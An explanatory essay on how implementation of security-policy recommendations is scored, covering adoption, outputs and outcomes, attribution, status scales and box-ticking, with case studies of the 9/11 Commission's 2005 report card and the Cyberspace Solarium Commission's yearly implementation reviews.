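# Measuring whether security recommendations and AI safety commitments are carried out

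## What it means to implement a recommendation, and how it is scored

A recommendation set is a published list of actions that a commission, task force or expert review asks named parties to take. In security policy, some sets come from commissions that politicians appoint after an attack or when they fear one, such as the 9/11 Commission and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the United States. Others are multi-stakeholder, meaning that people from government, industry and civil society write them jointly, as the members of the Ransomware Task Force did. Still others come from permanent auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies on behalf of Congress. A commitment is an action that a company or government publicly promises to take itself. Software makers made commitments in the Secure by Design pledge, and AI companies made them at the White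 House and at a summit in Seoul.

Few of these lists are binding. Their writers seldom control a budget or have authority over the addressees, the bodies meant to act, and a temporary commission has often closed before the first deadline. Permanent watchdogs have a similar limit. Mark Bovens observed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that ombudsmen and many chambers of audit can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Enforcement falls to parliament, which can press the minister, who can then press the agency. Commitments are also mostly voluntary, and the company that makes one often has a say in the wording. Whether a list changes anything therefore depends partly on whether somebody checks later and what that person counts as done.

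### From decision to effect

One common recommendation is to require companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report cyberattacks to the government. Adoption is the decision to act on a recommendation. The United States adopted this one on 15 March 2022, when the president signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

Output is what is done next, and here it has taken far longer. The act left the details of the reporting duty to a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure. The proposed rule was due by March 2024 and the final one within 18 months of the proposal, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. CISA published its proposal in April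 2024 and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Afterwards, companies within its scope will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, from when they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

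Outcome is the change in security that results. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the law's purpose as a clearer picture of threats to American networks. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, said that such reports help the agency identify new attack campaigns and warn likely targets. A test of the outcome would therefore look for warnings that arrived in time and for attacks that failed because of them. A large number of reports would not be enough evidence, since many could be low-impact. Wiley's lawyers noted, in a passage that Mondaq republished, that some commenters on the proposed rule feared its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with such reports.

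Whether this recommendation has been implemented depends on which ordinary sense of the word a scorer uses. A scorer who required only a law could have marked it "implemented" in April 2022, because the law had passed. One who required the rule would still be waiting more than four years later. One who required evidence of better warnings could not yet start looking for the effects of mandatory reporting. A scorer could also point to smaller steps, such as the more detailed reporting form CISA released in November 2026. The form is a real output, although the agency's announcement did not mention CIRCIA.

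Adoption and outputs are worth scoring as well as outcomes. Adoption leaves a public record that anyone can check quickly, and an addressee can reasonably answer for its own outputs. Outcomes arrive late and depend on other people, including attackers. A ministry may finish every action on a list and still see more hospitals go offline because criminals have found a new way in. But scoring only adoption or outputs means assuming, without testing, that the action works.

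### Whose doing was it?

Suppose a commission had recommended the reporting law, CIRCIA, before Congress passed it. The commission could truthfully list the recommendation as implemented, but whether it deserved any credit depends on attribution, meaning whether the law passed because of the recommendation or would have passed anyway. SC Media ties CIRCIA to concern over SolarWinds, in which spies got into government networks through a software supplier, and over the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel network. Fears of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency. Given those events, Congress might well have acted without any commission.

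To judge whether a recommendation caused an action, a scorer can check whether the addressee had already planned it, whether a bill borrows the commission's wording, and whether officials named the recommendation when they explained their decision. These checks do not prove causation, and most scorecards omit them. A scorecard without attribution measures only how closely events matched the list, so a commission that recommends what is already under way will score well. It can also be unclear whether an output, such as a new law, caused a change in outcomes. If reported incidents rise after a reporting law takes effect, attacks may have increased, or companies may be reporting more of them.

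### Wording that a scorer can use

Some recommendations are too vague to score reliably. "Strengthen cooperation against ransomware" does not specify who must act or how much cooperation would be enough, so a generous scorer could accept one more meeting as implementation while a strict scorer accepted nothing. A review team at ICANN (2018), the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain name system, faced this problem when it assessed whether an earlier recommendation had achieved its intended effect. The recommendation had no direct metrics, so the team relied on indirect signs, which suggested that it had not.

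When the same team wrote its own list, it tried to follow the SMART criteria, which ICANN (2021) defines as specific, measurable, assignable, relevant and trackable. Other versions of the acronym include "achievable" and "time-bound". In the reporting example, the criteria would turn "improve incident reporting" into something like "By the end of 2027, the health ministry will require every hospital with more than 100 beds to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, and will publish each year how many reports it received and how quickly it warned other hospitals." The ministry is the assignee. The size threshold and time limit make the duty specific, the yearly figures make it measurable and trackable, and the warnings make it relevant because they serve the purpose of reporting.

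Outside reviewers often cannot give that much detail because they do not know the addressee's budget or systems. The ICANN team left part of the work to the people who would carry out its recommendations. A trivial recommendation, such as "Publish a leaflet by June", can also meet most of the criteria.

### The choices behind a score

Anyone who tracks a set of recommendations has to decide who scores them. The people who wrote them know what they meant, but have an interest in showing that the recommendations mattered. In a self-report, the addressee gives its own account of what it has done. It has the best information, but also the strongest motive to make its record look good. An independent audit comes from a body that neither wrote the recommendation nor has to carry it out, and can see evidence that isn't public.

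The next decision is what evidence to use, and it limits all the others. A scorer who works only from public documents cannot easily tell whether an action was never taken or just never announced. A rubric, a written set of indicators and scoring rules, lets two people score the same documents the same way, but it cannot make up for missing documents.

The scorer also needs a status scale, the set of categories into which each item must fall. If the only categories are "done" and "not done", the scale won't show four years of work on an unfinished rule. A middle category such as "in progress" can hide delay, since it would have described the CIRCIA rule in 2022 and still would. "On track" is a forecast, so it is only useful with a date. The scale also has to let an item's status fall, and the scorer has to return often enough to notice backsliding, where a recommendation loses a status it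 had reached because a later government closes an office or cuts a programme.

The choice of denominator, the total number of items used to calculate a percentage, can change the result more than anything else. One question is whether to count recommendations that the addressee has refused. By December 2024, ICANN's board had approved 25 of the 63 recommendations from one review and rejected the other 38. Completing all 25 would score 100% on the accepted recommendations but 40% on the full list.

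In an invented example that combines these choices, a commission on hospital cybersecurity publishes ten recommendations, each of which needs a law to authorise or fund it. Three years later, three people score the list. One counts the laws that parliament has passed, another counts finished actions, and the third counts only the items for which measurement has shown the intended improvement. The weights in the final column are rough guesses at how much each item would matter to a hospital under attack.

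| Recommendation | Law passed | Action finished | Improvement measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a national coordinator | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Publish a security guide | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Set up a working group | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Hold a yearly exercise | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Open a help line for hospitals under attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Require incident reporting | Yes | No | No | 5 |
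| Replace machines that no longer receive security updates | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Set minimum security standards | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Require tested offline backups | No | No | No | 5 |
| Make suppliers liable for known flaws | No | No | No | 5 |
| **Score, all items equal** | **80%** | **50%** | **10%** | |
| **Score, weighted** | **67%** | **17%** | **3%** | |

Every column is based on the same facts, reported honestly. The lowest figure may understate improvement, because a "No" under improvement may only mean that nobody checked; the guide and the exercise could have helped. If the scorers drop the two items that parliament refused, the unweighted figures rise to 100%, 63% and 13%. If the person counting finished actions gives half marks for the three laws still awaiting action, their figure rises from 50% to 65%.

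Equal weighting misleads most in the middle column, where half the list is finished, but it is the easy half, and a hospital is not much safer than before. Weighting the items lowers the score from 50% to 17%. However, whoever sets the weights largely sets the score, and a commission will struggle to defend giving one item a five and another a four. That is a fair reason to count items equally, provided the scorer does not present the total as a measure of progress. Alternatively, the scorer can publish the items one by one with a priority on each. The 2021 ICANN scorecard lists a designated priority and owner beside a recommendation, so a reader can see which important items are stuck and who owns them.

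### Accountability and box-ticking

The remaining choice is what happens after a bad score, and it decides whether a tracker holds anyone to account. Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The test has seven parts: the actor (1) has a relationship with the forum and (2) is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct; the forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement; and the actor (7) may face consequences.

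Some scholars hold that accountability requires only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens sides with those who also include consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". The consequence can be informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras, and it can come from someone other than the forum, as when parliament acts on an auditor's finding. A company that posts a yearly progress page is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone if nobody in particular can question it about the page.

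Bovens requires only that a consequence be possible, which is hard to check on a real scorecard because almost anything is possible. A stricter, more useful test is that the addressee has to answer to someone else and that a finding of inaction has a consequence an observer can trace, such as a hearing, a withheld payment, a lost contract or a reversed decision. A tracker that has reported inaction for years without any traceable consequence has done little more than keep a record.

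Box-ticking is a separate failing, in which a recorded status improves but the thing the recommendation was meant to change does not. To confirm a suspicion of box-ticking, an observer needs the status at two dates and direct evidence about the thing itself at the same dates. In the hospital example, that evidence might be the share of hospitals that can restore their records from backups.

An audit can reassure everyone without examining an organisation's work, because auditors find its procedures easier to inspect. The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, traced the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, saw this focus on procedures in British universities, where audit dealt less with students'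 education than with the institutional provision for it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, described how keeping an audit trail shapes the organisation that keeps it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s, that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. When employment offices rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases. If every recommendation on a list counts equally, an agency can likewise raise its score by carrying out the easiest ones.

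Campbell's point puts the two tests in conflict. Addressees have little reason to cheat on a scorecard that nobody acts on, but more reason with each consequence its users attach to a bad score. In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors earned fees based on how much pupils' test scores improved. They taught the children answers to questions on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to uncover this.

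## The 9/11 Commission's report card

In 2002 the US Congress set up the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, better known as the 9/11 Commission, to investigate why the government had failed to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, chaired the ten-member commission, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, was vice chair. In July 2004 the commission published a unanimous report with 41 recommendations, on subjects from airport checkpoints to policy towards Saudi Arabia. It closed on 21 August 2004, according to Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006).

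The commissioners then carried on as a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, with private funding and a tiny staff in Washington. During 2005 it held public sessions on what the government had and had not done, and Hamilton testified to Congress. At first the commissioners rated progress in words. ASIS International's *9/11 Commission Dismayed by Inaction* (2005) reported that they had assessed 28 recommendations and found "minimal progress" on 13, "unsatisfactory progress" on five and "insufficient progress" on one. For their final assessment, on 5 December 2005, they switched to letter grades from A to F. Later commissions, including the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, also kept assessing progress after publishing their reports.

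### The grades

The 9/11 Public Discourse Project's five-page *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) gives each of the 41 items a grade and a short comment. The table counts plus and minus grades under their letter.

| Part of the report card | A | B | C | D | F | Incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security and emergency response | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
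| Reform of government institutions | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Foreign policy and nonproliferation | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| **All recommendations** | **1** | **12** | **9** | **12** | **5** | **2** | **41** |

The only grade in the A range was an A-minus, for the effort against terrorist financing. The commissioners credited the government with winning the support of key countries and using financial data as intelligence, but said that the State and Treasury departments were fighting over turf and that the effort lacked leadership. One of the Fs was for keeping the overall intelligence budget secret. The comment on that grade began "No action has been taken", which anyone could have confirmed.

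Other grades are harder to interpret because the commissioners did not score the same stage each time. They gave an F for distributing homeland security grants without regard to risk, but noted that it would become an A if a provision in a House bill passed. That grade measured adoption, since it could have changed before any city received more money. The D for scholarship and exchange programmes was closer to a score for outcomes. Funding had increased, but the commissioners gave the low grade partly because the number of young people coming from the Middle East to study had fallen by 2%, after falls of 9% and 10% in the two previous years. Standardising security clearances earned a B for a plan published the month before, not for results, with the comment "All the hard work is ahead."

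The commissioners published no criteria for the grades and did not explain how the ten of them had agreed on them. Richard Falkenrath, who had worked on homeland security in the Bush White House until 2004, attacked the report card on this point the next day. *9/11 Commission* (Falkenrath, 2005) accepted several of the criticisms, including those of the grant formula and Congress's committee structure. But the commission could read classified documents and compel sworn testimony, and the private group that issued the grades could do neither. Falkenrath asked what evidence supported the C for the FBI's new national security workforce, and whether the grades measured genuine progress or "merely its fealty to their recommendations". Juliette Kayyem of Harvard made a related objection to the D for international cooperation on border security, telling the broadcaster VOA that some of the work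 was classified.

These objections weaken some grades much more than others. The commissioners needed no special access to see that Congress had not changed the grant formula, but readers had to trust the commissioners' judgement on the FBI and on diplomacy with Saudi Arabia.

### The election and the 2007 act

Fox News led its story, *Former Sept. 11 Panel Gives U.S. Bad Report Card*, with the commissioners' phrase "more Fs than As". The White House released a fact sheet on what it had done, and the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said the president was committed to most of the recommendations, as American City & County's *More F's Than A's* reported. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, said the results showed that the administration and Congress were neglecting the country's defences, according to PBS (2005). Supporters of the government's policy could use the grades too. In a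 2006 Senate speech, in the official record on GovInfo, a senator cited the top mark for terrorist financing to defend a programme that tracked it.

No one was obliged to answer the commissioners, however. Their project shut down on 31 December 2005, less than four weeks after the grades came out, according to Indiana University's *A Guide to the Papers in the Modern Political Papers Collections*. Early in 2006 Congress passed a budget bill that was already pending before the grades came out. It set a 2009 date for handing television frequencies to emergency services, for which the commissioners had promised to raise an F to a C. The grant formula and the secrecy of the intelligence budget did not change.

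Democrats campaigned in 2006 on a promise to enact the commission's remaining recommendations, and they won both houses of Congress that November. The first bill of the new House was meant to keep that promise, and the House passed it by 299 votes to 128 on 9 January 2007. President Bush signed the final version, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, on 3 August 2007.

Kean and Hamilton reviewed the 41 recommendations again in 2011 as leaders of the National Security Preparedness Group at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Their *Tenth Anniversary Report Card* listed nine as unfinished. The table tracks some of the items across the three dates.

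| Recommendation | Grade in 2005 | What the 2007 act did | Among the nine unfinished in 2011? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribute security grants by risk | F | Gave risk more weight and cut each state's guaranteed share | No |
| Publish the overall intelligence budget | F | Required a yearly total for the national intelligence programme | No |
| Check airline passengers against the full watch list | F | Required a plan for the new system | No |
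| Give emergency services enough radio spectrum | F | Funded compatible communications | Yes |
| Agree standards with allies for detaining terrorists | F | Set no common standard | Yes |
| Set up a privacy and civil liberties board | D | Made the board an independent agency | Yes |
| Reform Congress's oversight of intelligence | D | Left committee powers alone | Yes |
| Create a Director of National Intelligence | B | Made no major change to the director's powers | Yes |
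| Record visitors' entry and exit biometrically | B | Required an air-exit system for visa-free visitors | Yes |

The other three unfinished items were unified command at disasters, explosives detection in transport and secure identity documents. Secure documents had earned a B-minus in 2005, so three of the nine unfinished items had once received some of the better grades. The commissioners had given credit for what existed by then and noted in their comments what was still missing. A law had set standards for identity documents, but the new standards for birth certificates were late. The Director of National Intelligence had a framework of powers but still had to use them. The biometric system was running at 115 airports, but the government had not widely deployed the part that records exits.

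The privacy board was close to a box-ticking exercise. In 2005 the commissioners complained that it had no staff or work plan and had held no meetings. The 2007 act gave it more independence, so a tracker that scored adoption would have recorded progress. But the old members' terms ended in January 2008, and no new members took office for more than four years. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), the reviewer Glenn Hastedt described the board as virtually invisible under both Bush and Obama.

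### How much of the law was the report card's doing?

The act passes the simplest checks for attribution, because its title names the commission and it covers items that the government had declined to act on. But those items came from the commission's 2004 report, which was already a bestseller. The report card can only have helped by keeping them in view and influencing when Congress acted, and the evidence for that is weaker. The grades were public throughout 2006, yet Congress left most of the failing items alone until voters replaced its majority. The card may have helped the Democrats promise to enact the "remaining" recommendations, since it listed what remained, but they could probably have made a similar promise without it.

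Research on other commissions helps show how often recommendations are normally carried out. The political scientist Amy Zegart collected the unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001. The twelve studies, by blue-ribbon commissions, government bodies and think tanks, made 559 recommendations. In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) dropped 20 that had no actionable step or dealt narrowly with saving money, and 25 whose fate remained unclear after she consulted three key sources. That left 514, of which 340 concerned intelligence.

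Zegart scored the recommendations using government documents and interviews with people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies, with at least two sources for each. When the sources disagreed, she used the more generous answer. Even so, the agencies had fully implemented only 35 of the 340 (10%) by the time of the attacks. They had partly implemented 30 and implemented seven more to an unknown extent. They had taken no action on the other 268 (79%).

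Counting this way treats a request for another study as equal to a reorganisation of the CIA. Zegart acknowledged that the 35 successes included several minor recommendations to keep studying a problem, and a blog post, *9/11* (2007), said that most of the 35 were of that kind. If so, the 10% overstates how much changed. Equal counting also gives more weight to whoever writes the longest list. A House committee's staff contributed 74 of the intelligence items, while the Hart-Rudman Commission, a bipartisan panel that warned of an attack on American soil, contributed six. Another 54 came from the FBI's own strategic plan. Zegart defended counting everything on the grounds that it avoids judging with hindsight which ideas were good. But the count doesn't show whether the changes were worth making. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a critique of a related article by Zegart, objects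 that the article assumes a need to reorganise without justifying it.

Jordan Tama, another political scientist, reached a more favourable view by studying commissions instead of single recommendations. Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, analysed all 51 that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. Tama checked whether the government adopted each commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. Tama also interviewed 209 commission participants and officials and asked them to rate the commissions' effect on policy from one to five. The median was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

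Tama found that commissions had more effect when a disaster or scandal had prompted them, the executive branch had created them, and their mandate was narrow. According to the think tank FDD (2025), about half of the recommendations from executive-branch commissions formed in a crisis were adopted, compared with around 31% for commissions formed without a crisis. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama argues that a crisis makes the status quo unpopular, so politicians look for a proposal they can agree on, and a unanimous bipartisan panel can supply one.

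The two studies differ partly because Tama counted adoption and Zegart counted implementation. Tama chose adoption because commissions have usually disbanded before anyone carries out their proposals. The studies also cover different periods, and most of the panels Zegart studied did not follow a crisis. The Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. That was within Tama's two-year window but after the attacks, where Zegart's study ends.

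Tama's ratings also have a weakness, because many of the raters had served on the commissions. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in the same roundtable who had worked for one of the commissions, pointed out that some scores rested on as few as two interviews. A terrorism commission that reported in 2000 scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main proposals over the next year and a half. Tama replied that officials could consider quiet changes that an outsider would miss.

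Tama's general findings suggest the 9/11 Commission should have done worse than it did, since Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Tama attributes its success partly to its unanimity and its long campaign for its proposals, which is the best evidence that the Public Discourse Project was worth running. But the campaign's biggest result, the Intelligence Reform Act that created the Director of National Intelligence, came in December 2004, a year before the grades. The 2007 act came three years after the commission's report, outside Tama's two-year window. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama 2011) lists three major counterterrorism laws since the attacks and credits two of them to commissions, but the 2007 act is not on the list.

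Tama agrees with Hastedt that a commission needs a champion inside government, and adds that one may appear only after the report is out. Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the Hart-Rudman proposal after the attacks, and in 2007, as chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, he led the committee's work on the new act. Reform of congressional oversight had no champion strong enough. The commission wanted intelligence committees to have real control over the agencies and their money, which meant taking power from the armed services and appropriations committees. The president could not impose the change because each chamber decides its own committee structure, and the members whose votes were needed included those who stood to lose power.

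## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's annual assessments

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had less need than the 9/11 Commission to look for champions in Congress because several of its members were sitting legislators. Congress set it up in 2018 to find a strategy for protecting the country from major cyberattacks, and it started work in March 2019 with a budget of about $4 million. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired it. The other members included the director of the FBI and the chief executive of Southern Company, an electricity supplier. Mark Montgomery, the commission's executive director, described this history on a Lawfare podcast, *Grading the Trump Administration's Cybersecurity Efforts, with Rear Admiral (Ret.) Mark Montgomery* (Cedarbaum, Montgomery and Patja, 2025).

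In March 2020 the commission published 82 recommendations in six groups. They included creating a national cyber director and a cyber bureau in the State Department, strengthening CISA, and passing an incident-reporting law. Later white papers on subjects such as supply chains and disinformation added 34, bringing the total to 116.

The defence policy act for 2021 then required the commission to review each year how far the government had carried out its recommendations. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that the first review came out in August 2021. The commission closed as a government body late that year. Its work continued as CSC 2.0, a nonprofit project funded mostly by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. Montgomery directs CSC 2.0 and is a senior director at FDD.

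### What counts as implemented

Unlike the 9/11 commissioners, CSC 2.0 publishes definitions for its grades. The fifth and latest review, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), uses five statuses.

| Status | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Implemented | A law has passed, the president has issued an executive order, or there is "other definitive action taken" |
| Nearing or partial implementation | A bill or order has "a clear path to approval", or law or policy already covers part of the recommendation |
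| On track | Officials or legislators are considering a bill, order or policy, or there are "measurable/reported signs of progress" |
| Progress limited or delayed | Nobody has rejected the recommendation, but there are "no known policy actions underway" |
| Significant barriers | It is "not expected to move in the immediate future", though a crisis might revive it |

None of the statuses in the assessments depends on whether security improved. The highest status mostly measures adoption, and an instruction to act can be enough to earn it. The commission recommended a national cycle of risk management for critical infrastructure, and Ma counts this as fully implemented because a presidential memorandum of April 2024 directed the Department of Homeland Security to create one. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to "assess and address" the threat that quantum computers pose to national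 security systems. That recommendation counts as implemented because a law required an assessment, although later laws added a pilot programme and strategy provisions. Zegart's count of older recommendations had a similar weakness, since several of those counted as successes were requests for further study.

Sometimes a recommendation counts as "implemented" before the measure takes effect because of how it is worded. The commission asked Congress to pass an incident-reporting law, so the passage of CIRCIA was enough, even though the rule to carry it out was unfinished.

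A recommendation counts as "on track" if some legislators are considering a bill to implement it, even though most bills never pass.

### Five years of scores

The review has scored the same 82 recommendations every year, so the figures are comparable over time. Each percentage in Ma's chart corresponds to a whole number of recommendations. The last two rows of the table add categories together.

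| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 (22.0%) | 25 (30.5%) | 33 (40.2%) | 39 (47.6%) | 29 (35.4%) |
| Nearing implementation | 11 (13.4%) | 23 (28.0%) | 23 (28.0%) | 26 (31.7%) | 28 (34.1%) |
| On track | 36 (43.9%) | 22 (26.8%) | 18 (22.0%) | 10 (12.2%) | 14 (17.1%) |
| Progress limited | 13 (15.9%) | 10 (12.2%) | 7 (8.5%) | 6 (7.3%) | 9 (11.0%) |
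| Significant barriers | 4 (4.9%) | 2 (2.4%) | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (1.2%) | 2 (2.4%) |
| **Implemented or nearing** | 29 (35.4%) | 48 (58.5%) | 56 (68.3%) | 65 (79.3%) | 57 (69.5%) |
| **Implemented, nearing or on track** | 65 (79.3%) | 70 (85.4%) | 74 (90.2%) | 75 (91.5%) | 71 (86.6%) |

The 2025 headline figure could be 35%, 70% or 87%, depending on which categories count. The broadest version is the least useful because it had already reached 79% in August 2021, less than a year and a half after the commission published its report, and has stayed between 79% and 92% since.

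The headline measure has also changed from one year to the next. CSC 2.0's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024) opened with the share of recommendations in the top two categories, "about 80 percent", while Ma opened with the 35% that were fully implemented. The fully implemented share fell from 48% to 35%, and the share in the top two categories fell from 79% to 70%. Ma gives the 2024 figures for both measures straight after the headline, but anyone who remembered only the headlines would think the score had fallen from 80% to 35%.

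Journalists and lawyers have also confused the categories. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cyberspace Solarium Commission Outlines Ten New Cyber Policy Priorities* put "80% of Previous Cyber Recommendations Implemented" in a subheading, but the figure for that status was 48%. The law firm Wiley Rein's *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Successful Run, What’s Left to Do?* said the 80% included recommendations that were on track, but including those would have made it 92%. In 2025 CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* said the percentages had dropped in every category, but only "implemented" fell, and the other four rose.

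The review contains an error of its own. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations are implemented or nearing implementation, but the accompanying chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, a total of 79, or 68%. Adding the 18 that are on track gives 84%, so the writer may have combined the wrong categories or carried the sentence over from a year with better results. The chart is more likely to be right, since its five counts add up to 116.

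Subtracting the original 82 recommendations from that chart leaves the 34 from the white papers. Of these, 13 are implemented (38%), close to the rate for the original list. But four face significant barriers, compared with two of the original 82.

### What slipped in 2025

Ma says that "nearly a quarter" of the implemented recommendations lost that status. The share in the chart is slightly higher, since the number fell from 39 to 29, or by 26%. At least ten items must have dropped out of the top category, and more if any others entered it. The total for the top two categories fell by eight, and the total for the top three by four.

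The clearest case is the State Department's cyber bureau, which the department opened in April 2022 and Congress later wrote into law. Its first ambassador left on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump began his second term, and the administration had not named a successor by the time of the review. Ma downgraded the recommendation from fully to partially implemented because of cuts to the department's funding and staff.

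The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined the intelligence agencies' information on cyber threats, closed after the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that it would shut. The Biden administration had re-established it. Companies that run critical infrastructure lost the monthly classified briefings they had received through one of its programmes.

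CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce, including people whose job was to exchange information with companies. The White House also proposed cutting its budget by almost 17%, though a House committee approved a cut of only 5%. Whether this undoes the recommendation to strengthen CISA depends on the starting point. By Montgomery's figures, the agency's budget was $1.3 billion in 2019 and almost $3 billion in 2024, and in late 2025 he expected it to get about $2.7 billion. That would leave it weaker than in 2024 but with about twice the money it had before the commission reported.

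CSC 2.0's yearly rescoring recorded this backsliding within months. A scorecard that counted only laws passed would have missed it, because the law behind the State Department's bureau and the one that created the national cyber director were still in force. The count would have stayed at 39 or gone up while one office closed and others lost their staff.

The reversals also expose a gap in the definitions, which rank an executive order as highly as a law even though an order is much easier to undo. A Biden order of May 2021 implemented a recommendation to use federal purchasing rules to improve security. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to rewrite those rules and drop whatever the law did not require, including cybersecurity provisions. With an extra column showing whether each implemented item rested on a law, an order or an agency's own decision, readers in 2024 could have seen which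 ones a new president could reverse quickly.

### Implementation or disagreement?

The 2025 review graded an administration whose policies its writers openly opposed. Montgomery, speaking to Cedarbaum and colleagues, defended the timing. He said that every change of government disrupts policy for three to five months, whichever party wins, but that this review's cut-off was about 31 August, more than seven months after the inauguration. He said that grades fell mainly for recommendations that needed a workforce to carry them out.

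The commission's politics also make a simple partisan explanation less likely. Congress created it as a bipartisan body during Trump's first term, and CPO Magazine describes FDD as neoconservative and the earlier reviews as generally supportive of Trump's policies. Ma also criticises the Biden administration, for dismissing Congress's concerns about planning to keep the economy running after a major attack. The closure of the intelligence centre is a fact regardless of the reasons for it.

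The case is weaker where the administration had decided that a programme was wrong in principle. Montgomery called the removal of the government's work against disinformation "another reason they got a bad grade". The administration said this work had suppressed conservative opinion, and Montgomery answered that he had seen no sign of it. A scorer can accurately record that the programmes ended, but the grade then measures how far policy is from what the commission wanted, and a voter who shared the administration's view would read a low score as success.

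The status scale has no category for this kind of disagreement. "Progress limited" applies only to recommendations that nobody has rejected, and "significant barriers" implies that an idea is still worth taking up in a crisis. A "considered and refused" category would distinguish neglect from a deliberate decision. This gap affects the headline figure less than the full list, because only two of the original 82 recommendations deal directly with foreign influence campaigns and political advertising, while the full list also includes seven from a white paper on disinformation.

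A more serious doubt is whether the scorers applied the same standard to every item. The written definitions don't explain how an implemented item can lose that status while the law behind it remains in force. Read literally, they would have kept the State Department's bureau in the top category. Ma's decision to downgrade it was reasonable, since the commission did not have in mind a bureau that is short of money and has no ambassador, but it replaced a test of whether the recommendation was adopted with a test of whether the office could do its job. Other items would struggle to pass the second test. For example, a defence act created CISA's joint planning group for companies and government, but the group had so few staff left that plans to add hundreds of partners stalled. Its entry still says that the act "fully implemented" the recommendation. Part of the fall in 2025 may therefore come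 from a stricter reading of some items, and the yearly totals don't show how large that part is.

Some of the evidence also consists of cuts that were only proposed. The president's budget proposed cutting $325 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's cybersecurity standards, but appropriators in both chambers refused and raised its funding. NIST had already lost hundreds of staff, so the entry still records a real loss, but a smaller one than the proposed cut would have caused.

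Montgomery said that CISA's acting head had reported losing about 1,100 of 3,300 staff with no appreciable change in the agency's ability to do its job. Montgomery added that in 35 years of leading military organisations, nobody had ever told him that cutting a third of the workforce was the key to success. His scepticism is understandable, but neither man offered a measurement of the cuts' effect. Figures on how quickly CISA warned companies before and after the cuts would have helped settle the question.

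### Authors as their own examiners

Montgomery ran the commission, now runs CSC 2.0, the project that grades its recommendations, and helped to grade them. The first version of the 2025 review, Ma and Montgomery's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), names him as co-author, although a later version credits only Ma. King, the commission's former chairman, signed the summary as an adviser. CSC 2.0 describes its mission as "assessing and advocating for the commission's work", two tasks that are hard to combine.

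Because the assessors know what they meant each recommendation to achieve, they can score it by its purpose as well as its wording. For example, the commission asked Congress to amend the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on company reporting, to cover cybersecurity. Congress did not, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, issued rules requiring listed companies to disclose serious incidents. Ma counts the recommendation as implemented. An outsider who followed the wording might have marked it as a failure, although investors now get much of the information the commission wanted them to have.

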